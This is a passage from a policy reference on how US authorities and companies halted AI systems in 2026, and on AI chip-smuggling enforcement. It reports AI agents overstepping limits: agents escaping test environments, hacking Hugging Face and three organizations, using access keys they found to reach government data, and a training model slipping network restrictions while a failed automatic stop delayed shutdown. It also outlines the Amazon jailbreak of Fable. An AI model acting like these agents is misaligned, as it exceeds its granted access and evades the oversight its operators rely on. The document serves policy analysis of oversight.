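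This membership gives the Force direct access to the President, which matters for a decision to override a major company. Ferguson's commission has made companies destroy models in past settlements, and Bessent's department runs economic sanctions. But none of the four leaders heads CISA, the FBI or the Commerce Department. Clayton coordinates the intelligence agencies but does not command NSA, which belongs to the Department of War.

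The leaders also disagree about how much oversight the industry needs. Curi describes Bessent and Wiles as supporters of some oversight, including the voluntary reviews, while Michael and Sacks worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor denies that the administration is neglecting the subject and argues that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete. He has suggested that the Force may end up dividing AI regulation among several agencies. Each agency would then work in a field it knows, but it would still be unclear who leads in an emergency that crosses those fields.

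Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. This began a 120-day period that ends on February 12, 2027. The members asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Of all the 2026 assignments, the last of these comes closest to addressing loss of control. According to Horizon's June guide, Sacks co-chairs the council and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sits on it. Both know the industry well, but a report on whether companies control their models would be more convincing from people with less at stake.

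Michael will build a system for AI companies to report problems, which is the work with the most immediate use in an accident. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, says the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. If it works, a company with a runaway process would know whom to call. But a report would not by itself bring help from CISA, the FBI or the cloud providers, so somebody would also have to plan the response.

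The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the members discussed no new laws or rules at the October 15 meeting, so the warning depends on existing powers and on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the administration. In mid-October the Force was focusing on ways to use current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026). For a domestic training run, that leaves it with the untested and indirect powers described in the legal analysis.

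Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also run a working group on the accord. One possible result is a self-regulatory organization, which Clayton may let industry leaders create, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Wall Street has such a body, which writes rules for brokers and can fine or expel them. Clayton knows the model well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises that body. An AI version could require its members to report accidents and to pause a model after a serious one, and it could probably change its rules faster than a federal agency. It would have no authority over a developer that refused to join unless Congress made membership compulsory, as it has for most brokers. Vinh Nguyen of CFR, whose priorities Daws describes, also wants the Force to address the security of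 open-weight models and the dialogue with China, two problems that American companies cannot solve through self-regulation.

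## Government orders and company pauses that stopped AI systems

In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market with an export control letter, which was the closest thing to a test of the government's powers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. In September, OpenAI stopped its own training after one of its models got past the restrictions on its internet access.

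### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for the public and had safeguards meant to block help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

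Some officials were already uneasy. The administration had approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the added organizations, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. Jassy reportedly added that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models were a concern. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

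Officials say they spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. But the company's side says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, in any country. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

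The letter applied only to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality that evening, so it shut out Americans too. Lutnick seems to have intended this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him on a call that the order meant "we can't have the model out", Lutnick answered, "That's the point", according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

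The Commerce Department thus used a law about foreign trade to shut down a product inside the United States. This worked because Anthropic could not separate its customers by citizenship. A developer that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, and Commerce would have needed another law to stop it.

### The disputed jailbreak

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. According to her account, which thezvi reproduces, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when the researchers asked it to do that instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris thought this was ordinary defensive work that every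 AI model should be able to do.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its own Haiku 4.5.

The administration considered the jailbreak much more serious. According to Rozenshtein, White House adviser David Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking added that Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing access while it investigated the report.

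Both accounts could be partly right, since the demonstration may have been harmless even though the safeguard that failed was protecting an unusually capable model. thezvi, who considers the order a blunder, compares this argument to a bear that leaves its cage and eats two flowers, where the worrying part is that it got out. He also proposes an experiment that could settle the matter by testing whether the same trick lets Fable find an unrepaired flaw in real software that Mythos can find and weaker models cannot. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new but weaker evidence about how far someone could take the technique.

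It is also unclear who judged the danger for the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler pointed to CAISI, the department's testing center, when asked whether BIS had done its own analysis. But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this, but if its account is accurate, either CAISI changed its view of the safeguards after further tests, or the department acted because of what the model could do without them.

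### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But no one had used that regulation to require a license for every foreigner, including, for example, a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco.

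The main legal dispute is about what a user receives. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Under the export regulations, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not a release. BIS also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules, and all three were still on its website in June 2026.

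Commerce could reply that rivals can use distillation to train imitations on a model's answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. Harvard Law Review offers a close analogy that weakens this argument. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, but the regulations still exclude that version from the definition of a deemed export. If that slow and difficult reconstruction does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

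Rozenshtein also suggests that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop, for example, tools for cyberattacks. This theory would avoid the question of access, because the user certainly receives the answer, but it would better support a narrower order covering only dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the models themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

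The first lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. Legion had built its platform on Fable, and on June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, which it blamed for "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control law, and that the emergency powers act's exemption for informational materials protected the models. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so Legion no longer needed urgent relief, an example of how a short order can end before a court has time to examine it.

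In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. Finally, they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for controls on emerging technology.

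Kessler said in July that no interagency review was necessary. The State, War and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval. This saves time, and a surprise order has to be quick. It also means that Commerce could act without formally consulting the State Department, which handles relations with allies. According to an account that thezvi quotes, Britain's prime minister asked for an exemption for British nationals and companies and did not get one. The order also applied to staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

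### Approval by list

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, which were listed in an annex to a second letter. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable stayed off the market. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

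By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks suspicious requests. It stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff and computing power to joint work, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. The order therefore led Anthropic to commit to early testing, which the executive order of June 2 had only invited developers to do.

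Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily someone could discover the technique. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. An agreed scale would have given Anthropic and the government specific criteria to discuss on June 12. It would be less useful for a runaway system, because it rates what human attackers gain.

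OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government. That comes close to customer-by-customer approval, but its statement doesn't make clear whether officials approved each name or only saw the list. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that both companies disliked the case-by-case approach. OpenAI said the process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

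OpenAI limited its release without receiving a letter like Anthropic's, but after June 12 every developer knew the possible consequences of refusing. According to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS could restrict the spread of models whose developers ignored the voluntary process.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of War when Lutnick's letter arrived. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its terms barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. On February 24, 2026, he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Amodei refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws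 on a later court opinion. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also came during this dispute.

The administration then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by September 2. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the military was using Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran.

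Hegseth had also said that defense contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Most legal experts thought the law did not allow this, and the formal notice covered only work on defense contracts. Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two separate designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under the 2018 law on excluding risky suppliers. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion.

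The ruling gives the government more freedom as a customer than the text of the 2018 law might suggest, because the dispute began over contract terms rather than a suspected backdoor. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk. The ruling does not help the government stop a model that other customers use, and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable while the exclusion was in force.

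The dispute also made it harder to judge the government's motives in June. In February officials had wanted fewer limits on Claude, and less than four months later they wanted Anthropic to withdraw its newest models. Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that hostility to Anthropic was not the only motive, since OpenAI was on better terms with the White House. But OpenAI received a request before it released the model, while Anthropic received a 90-minute deadline and a letter threatening criminal penalties.

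### Agents outside their test environments

The other halts of 2026 followed incidents caused by the models' own behavior, including escapes from test environments that summer. In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of its hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and hacked three organizations. In June an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, but Australian authorities learned of it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

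On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also acted in unexpected ways while collecting information from US federal websites over the summer (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. In another, agents used access keys they had found to reach government data. The evaluation group Transluce reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, though OpenAI did not confirm this.

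OpenAI warned the agencies concerned. The SEC said no nonpublic information was involved, and the Education Department said it found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Little else is publicly known about the federal role in the incidents, and no published account describes an agency detecting one of these AI agents while it was active or helping to shut it down. Agencies may have done so in secret, but it is a poor sign that OpenAI had to tell them about activity on their own websites.

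### OpenAI's two pauses

On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tightened the security of its research systems.

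The second pause followed an accident similar to the invented Friday evening scenario that opens this reference. On September 20, an internal research model found a gap in the network restrictions around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have shut down automatically but didn't. According to TechSpot, about two and a half hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

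OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. The pause, which it announced on September 25, lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed the work on October 1 in environments with no internet access. It did not resume training the model that had escaped, and planned to replace it with a new run that included further alignment work. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as AI develops.

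OpenAI has since repaired the step that failed. Its paper *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Such a system could have shortened the September escape by more than two hours if somebody had given the order as soon as the alert came in. Somebody at OpenAI must still give the order, and the system can stop only the jobs it controls.

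OpenAI made both decisions itself. There is no public sign that a federal agency asked for either pause, checked that the work had stopped, or agreed to the restart. In the week of the September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

### The cases compared

The table compares four cases at each of the six steps in a halt.

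| Step | Fable and Mythos order | Exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon | OpenAI's September 20 escape | Agents in outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Companies called officials, two days after release | Came from contract talks | Automatic alert within 15 minutes | Australia learned about three months later |
| Judge the danger | Disputed | A court accepted the department's reasons | OpenAI's staff | Companies' own reviews; some outside researchers |
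| Authority | Export rules, on a doubtful theory | 2018 purchasing law, upheld on appeal | The company's own machines | Developers control their agents |
| Act | Anthropic cut access in under five hours | Up to 180 days | By hand, after the automatic stop failed | No known federal part |
| Confirm | Easy for public access, hard for internal use | The department can search its own systems | No known outside check | Affected agencies checked their own systems |
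| Prevent others from continuing | Partly, through the limits on GPT-5.6 | Not an aim | No limit on competitors | Disclosure only |

### How quickly and how precisely

In June, the government went from Amazon's first warnings to a shutdown in about a day, most of which was spent on calls and argument. The shutdown was technically simple because Anthropic ran the models on machines it could control and only had to refuse further requests.

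An order issued as quickly as Lutnick's June letter would still have arrived after the September 20 run had ended. The escape was over less than three hours after the alert, and officials would first have had to learn of it, assess it and find a legal basis for acting. A fast response to an accident inside a company has to come from the company, and the government could probably help most by testing the stop mechanism in advance.

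The Pentagon case was slow for a different reason. Removing a model from military systems means finding everywhere staff and contractors use it and providing a working replacement. The department allowed itself six months, even though it had called the model a significant risk and could give orders to its own staff. An emergency shutdown of military AI could be faster, but commanders would be without the model until a replacement was ready.

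The June 12 order was also much broader than the problem required. It cut off every customer at once, although the government had recently made a narrower request. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked the company to cut off one global telecommunications company, and that it did so quickly. Other reports identified that customer as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The June order was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it interrupted the work of Glasswing members who were using Mythos to repair their own software, which would have made such attacks harder.

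The eventual fix was the most precise measure, because the new classifier blocks a particular behavior and leaves the rest of the model available. It took about two weeks to build and test. A broad shutdown followed by a narrow fix may be sensible when officials do not yet know how bad a fault is. But they would need to say at the start what evidence or repair would end the shutdown, and the members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick could not tell what would end this one.

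### Evidence and cooperation

Anthropic shut the models down without knowing exactly what it was accused of. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company said the letter gave no specific details and that Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. This secrecy made the order less useful even for the government's own purposes, because engineers can fix a fault faster if someone shows it to them, though officials may have had classified reasons for the order that they could not share.

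Bad evidence could also lead officials to stop too few systems. If other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report as easily as Anthropic says, shutting down Fable left attackers with several other models that could find them, including a Chinese one. If officials were worried about Mythos's rarer abilities, their case depended on tests that outsiders have not seen.

In June, the government relied on Anthropic to cut off access rather than doing so itself. Anthropic disagreed but complied, partly because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company also had other reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. Bove writes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that it had recently filed papers for a public share offering, which a long dispute with the government could have disrupted.

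Companies' cooperation depended on what the government asked for. Anthropic gave up one customer on request, but it refused to withdraw its newest product until it received a formal order. OpenAI accepted a limited release of GPT-5.6, which delayed its revenue without ending it. A company would probably resist more strongly if the government told it to abandon a training run that had cost billions of dollars, especially if it thought a competitor would finish first.

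OpenAI's pauses required no outside pressure of this kind, and the company could examine its own evidence. But it had reasons to keep its pauses as short as possible. It alone decided when its safeguards were good enough, and its competitors had not committed to waiting. A joint pause would ease the competitive pressure but could create legal trouble. Subscribers sued several AI companies in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development was an illegal agreement among competitors.

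### Stopping deployment and stopping training

The June order stopped people from using two finished models. Anthropic kept the weights, and Lutnick did not order it to delete them or to stop training. During the shutdown, the company trained the classifier that got Fable back on the market. Its American employees could legally have used Mythos to help build the next model. If the danger had been in the model itself rather than in what customers might do with it, the order would have left much of that danger in place.

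The order could still have slowed training, because it kept foreign researchers away from the models for two weeks. Lutnick gave Anthropic's foreign staff access to Mythos again on June 26, four days before the controls on Fable ended.

A halt to deployment is also easier to verify than a pause in internal work. Anyone with an account could check on the night of June 12 that Fable no longer answered. OpenAI had stopped its most advanced work for five days before it told the public. An outsider would have needed to know which jobs were running in its data centers, and which models they involved, to confirm that pause.

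The two kinds of halt also responded to different dangers. In June officials worried that people would misuse a model, a familiar problem for agencies that deal with hackers and spies. In September a model in training had acted on its own, which is much closer to a loss of control. Only the September halt stopped training, and OpenAI's staff did it without the government.

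## The enforcement record on AI chip exports

Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China. These four years of enforcement are the best available evidence on whether American agencies can keep compute from a determined party with the money to buy it.

### How enforcement works

A company that wants to sell a restricted chip to China has to apply to BIS for a license. Sales to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore face fewer restrictions, so smuggling schemes usually start with an apparently legal sale there. After delivery, BIS officers stationed abroad can visit the buyer to check whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork.

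BIS can fine a company, hold its shipments or put it on the export blacklist. But as of July 2026, it had added nobody to that list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a count cited by S&P Global. In criminal cases, BIS agents and the FBI investigate, sometimes with Homeland Security, and the Justice Department brings charges. Homeland Security's customs officers can also stop outgoing cargo. Intelligence agencies can help identify front companies and their Chinese customers, though prosecutors may be unable to use secret information in open court.

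Manufacturers do much of the daily checking, deciding whether a new customer looks genuine. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that this was difficult because chips probably leaked from the company's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

### Estimates of smuggled chips

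There is no official count of smuggled chips. In an early forecast, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington research organization, expected that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. It wrote that the government would ideally hold the number to tens or hundreds, well below what one AI laboratory needs.

The real number was probably much higher. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They calculated this by multiplying the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sold. They argued that smuggling was to be expected because China has long smuggled American technology and this has rarely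 led to penalties.

The most detailed estimate so far is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI's growth. It measures chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. Its median for all smuggling through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, and it is 90 percent confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch calculated the total in two ways and combined the results:

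1. It added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this sum to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divided by the share of smuggling that comes to light. The median result is 530,000.
2. It multiplied the number of gray-market sellers by their sales, as CNAS had done, and scaled the result up because some buyers avoid such sellers. The median result is 700,000.

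The first method depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch estimates at 25 percent, within a range of 10 to 80 percent. Each detected chip represents four smuggled chips if the rate is 25 percent, and ten if it is 10 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, and Epoch drew partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the 282,000. Epoch treated them as separate, but prosecutors connected them in December 2026. If some of the same servers appear in both, Epoch counted them twice.

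The table compares these estimates with one by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who built on the CNAS figure. It counts chips of any model, and the brackets give 90 percent ranges. The yearly medians do not add up exactly to the totals.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) |
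| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but the later two are partly based on CNAS's. Customs records offer a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. The $3.2 billion gap is hard to explain by the innocent discrepancies that often appear in trade statistics.

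C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. One is direct purchase by universities and research institutes.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting servers that contained Nvidia chips: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro who had joined its board in 2023; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Jay Clayton, who now leads the Super Intelligence Force, was the US attorney in charge. The case has not yet gone to trial, so the following is the prosecutors' account.

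The group sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, and at least $510 million of them reached China in April and May 2025 alone. The servers went from the United States through Taiwan to countries in Southeast Asia, where workers repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China, according to the Reuters reporters Singh, Freifeld and Nellis. As the front company's orders grew, the manufacturer's compliance staff held shipments and began audits, but Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted.

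The group also staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025 the Commerce Department planned to check the equipment in person. Before the visit, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, stuck them on dummies and repacked the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

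On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used several companies to hide orders for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Scribner's *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that Shao faces up to 30 years in prison, but both Shao and Chang are fugitives.

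Journalists had raised suspicions about Megaspeed well before the government charged anyone over its orders. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but that Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have been in China, in storage or with another customer, and Epoch's model allows that none reached China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Oreskovic cites a New York Times report, based on US intelligence sources, that several Megaspeed executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency.

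The evidence is firmer in a smaller case involving a company called Hao Global, where the parties to a plea deal accepted that 1,776 chips had probably reached China.

In the Super Micro case, company staff noticed something odd and BIS held some shipments long before anyone was charged. But the charges came ten months after the $510 million of deliveries. By then Chinese customers could have been using the chips for most of a year, and a conviction would not recover the chips.

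### BIS's staff and budget

BIS's enforcement unit is small, and its head wants it to more than double. The table gives the figures for fiscal year 2026 and the administration's request for 2027. Figures for the whole bureau come from Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, and the rest come from Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*.

| | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
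| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |
| Budget of the whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |

Kessler told Congress in July that the bureau's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but the largest recent settlements Kessler lists concern chipmaking equipment, design software and car electronics rather than AI chips.

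Congress may not provide the money. The bureau requested $303 million for 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), and received $68 million less. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and last made a bureau-wide one in 2016. The overseas staff has grown from the 12 export control officers that Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported in June 2025, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs.

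If Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is right, smugglers moved about 11,000 chips for each of the 25 officials now overseas. These officials also have to watch for machine tools, aircraft parts and electronics bound for Russia, Iran and elsewhere. The servers that allegedly reached China in two months were worth $510 million, four times the enforcement unit's annual budget.

The task is also growing quickly. Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. Many of these chips go to big American companies and need little monitoring. But if the number crossing borders grows at a similar rate, doubling the staff once will not be enough for long.

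### Checking where a chip is

Automatic location checks could reduce the need for visits. A trusted computer at a known place sends a random number to the chip over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the reply takes.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. It cannot be in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The method gives only a maximum distance, and a slow connection makes a chip look farther away than it is. For a chip near the Chinese border, the trusted computer would have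 to be very close to rule out that the chip is in China.

A location check would probably have exposed the dummy servers, because an empty box with the right label cannot sign a response. It would also detect thousands of chips going offline at once. However, a chip may stop responding because it is broken, switched off or disconnected from the internet, so someone would have to inspect it in person. A skilled thief who extracted a chip's secret key could also send valid responses from another machine. The check cannot show what a chip is computing or who is renting it. Chinese companies can generally rent chips in Malaysia legally, and a location check would show those chips in their expected location.

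The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including signals of this kind and periodic inspections. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Laiba Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that periodic inspections need not be random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The Super Micro case supports this objection, because the defendants allegedly knew about the inspection in time to prepare for it.

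The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

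The annual defense bill, dated December 8, includes language from the act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so some version of this one will probably become law. If the one-year deadline survives, the requirement might not begin until the end of 2027. No BIS rule yet requires exported chips to report their location. In his July testimony, Kessler asked for more agents but did not mention location checks. He told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

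### Changes in chip sale policy

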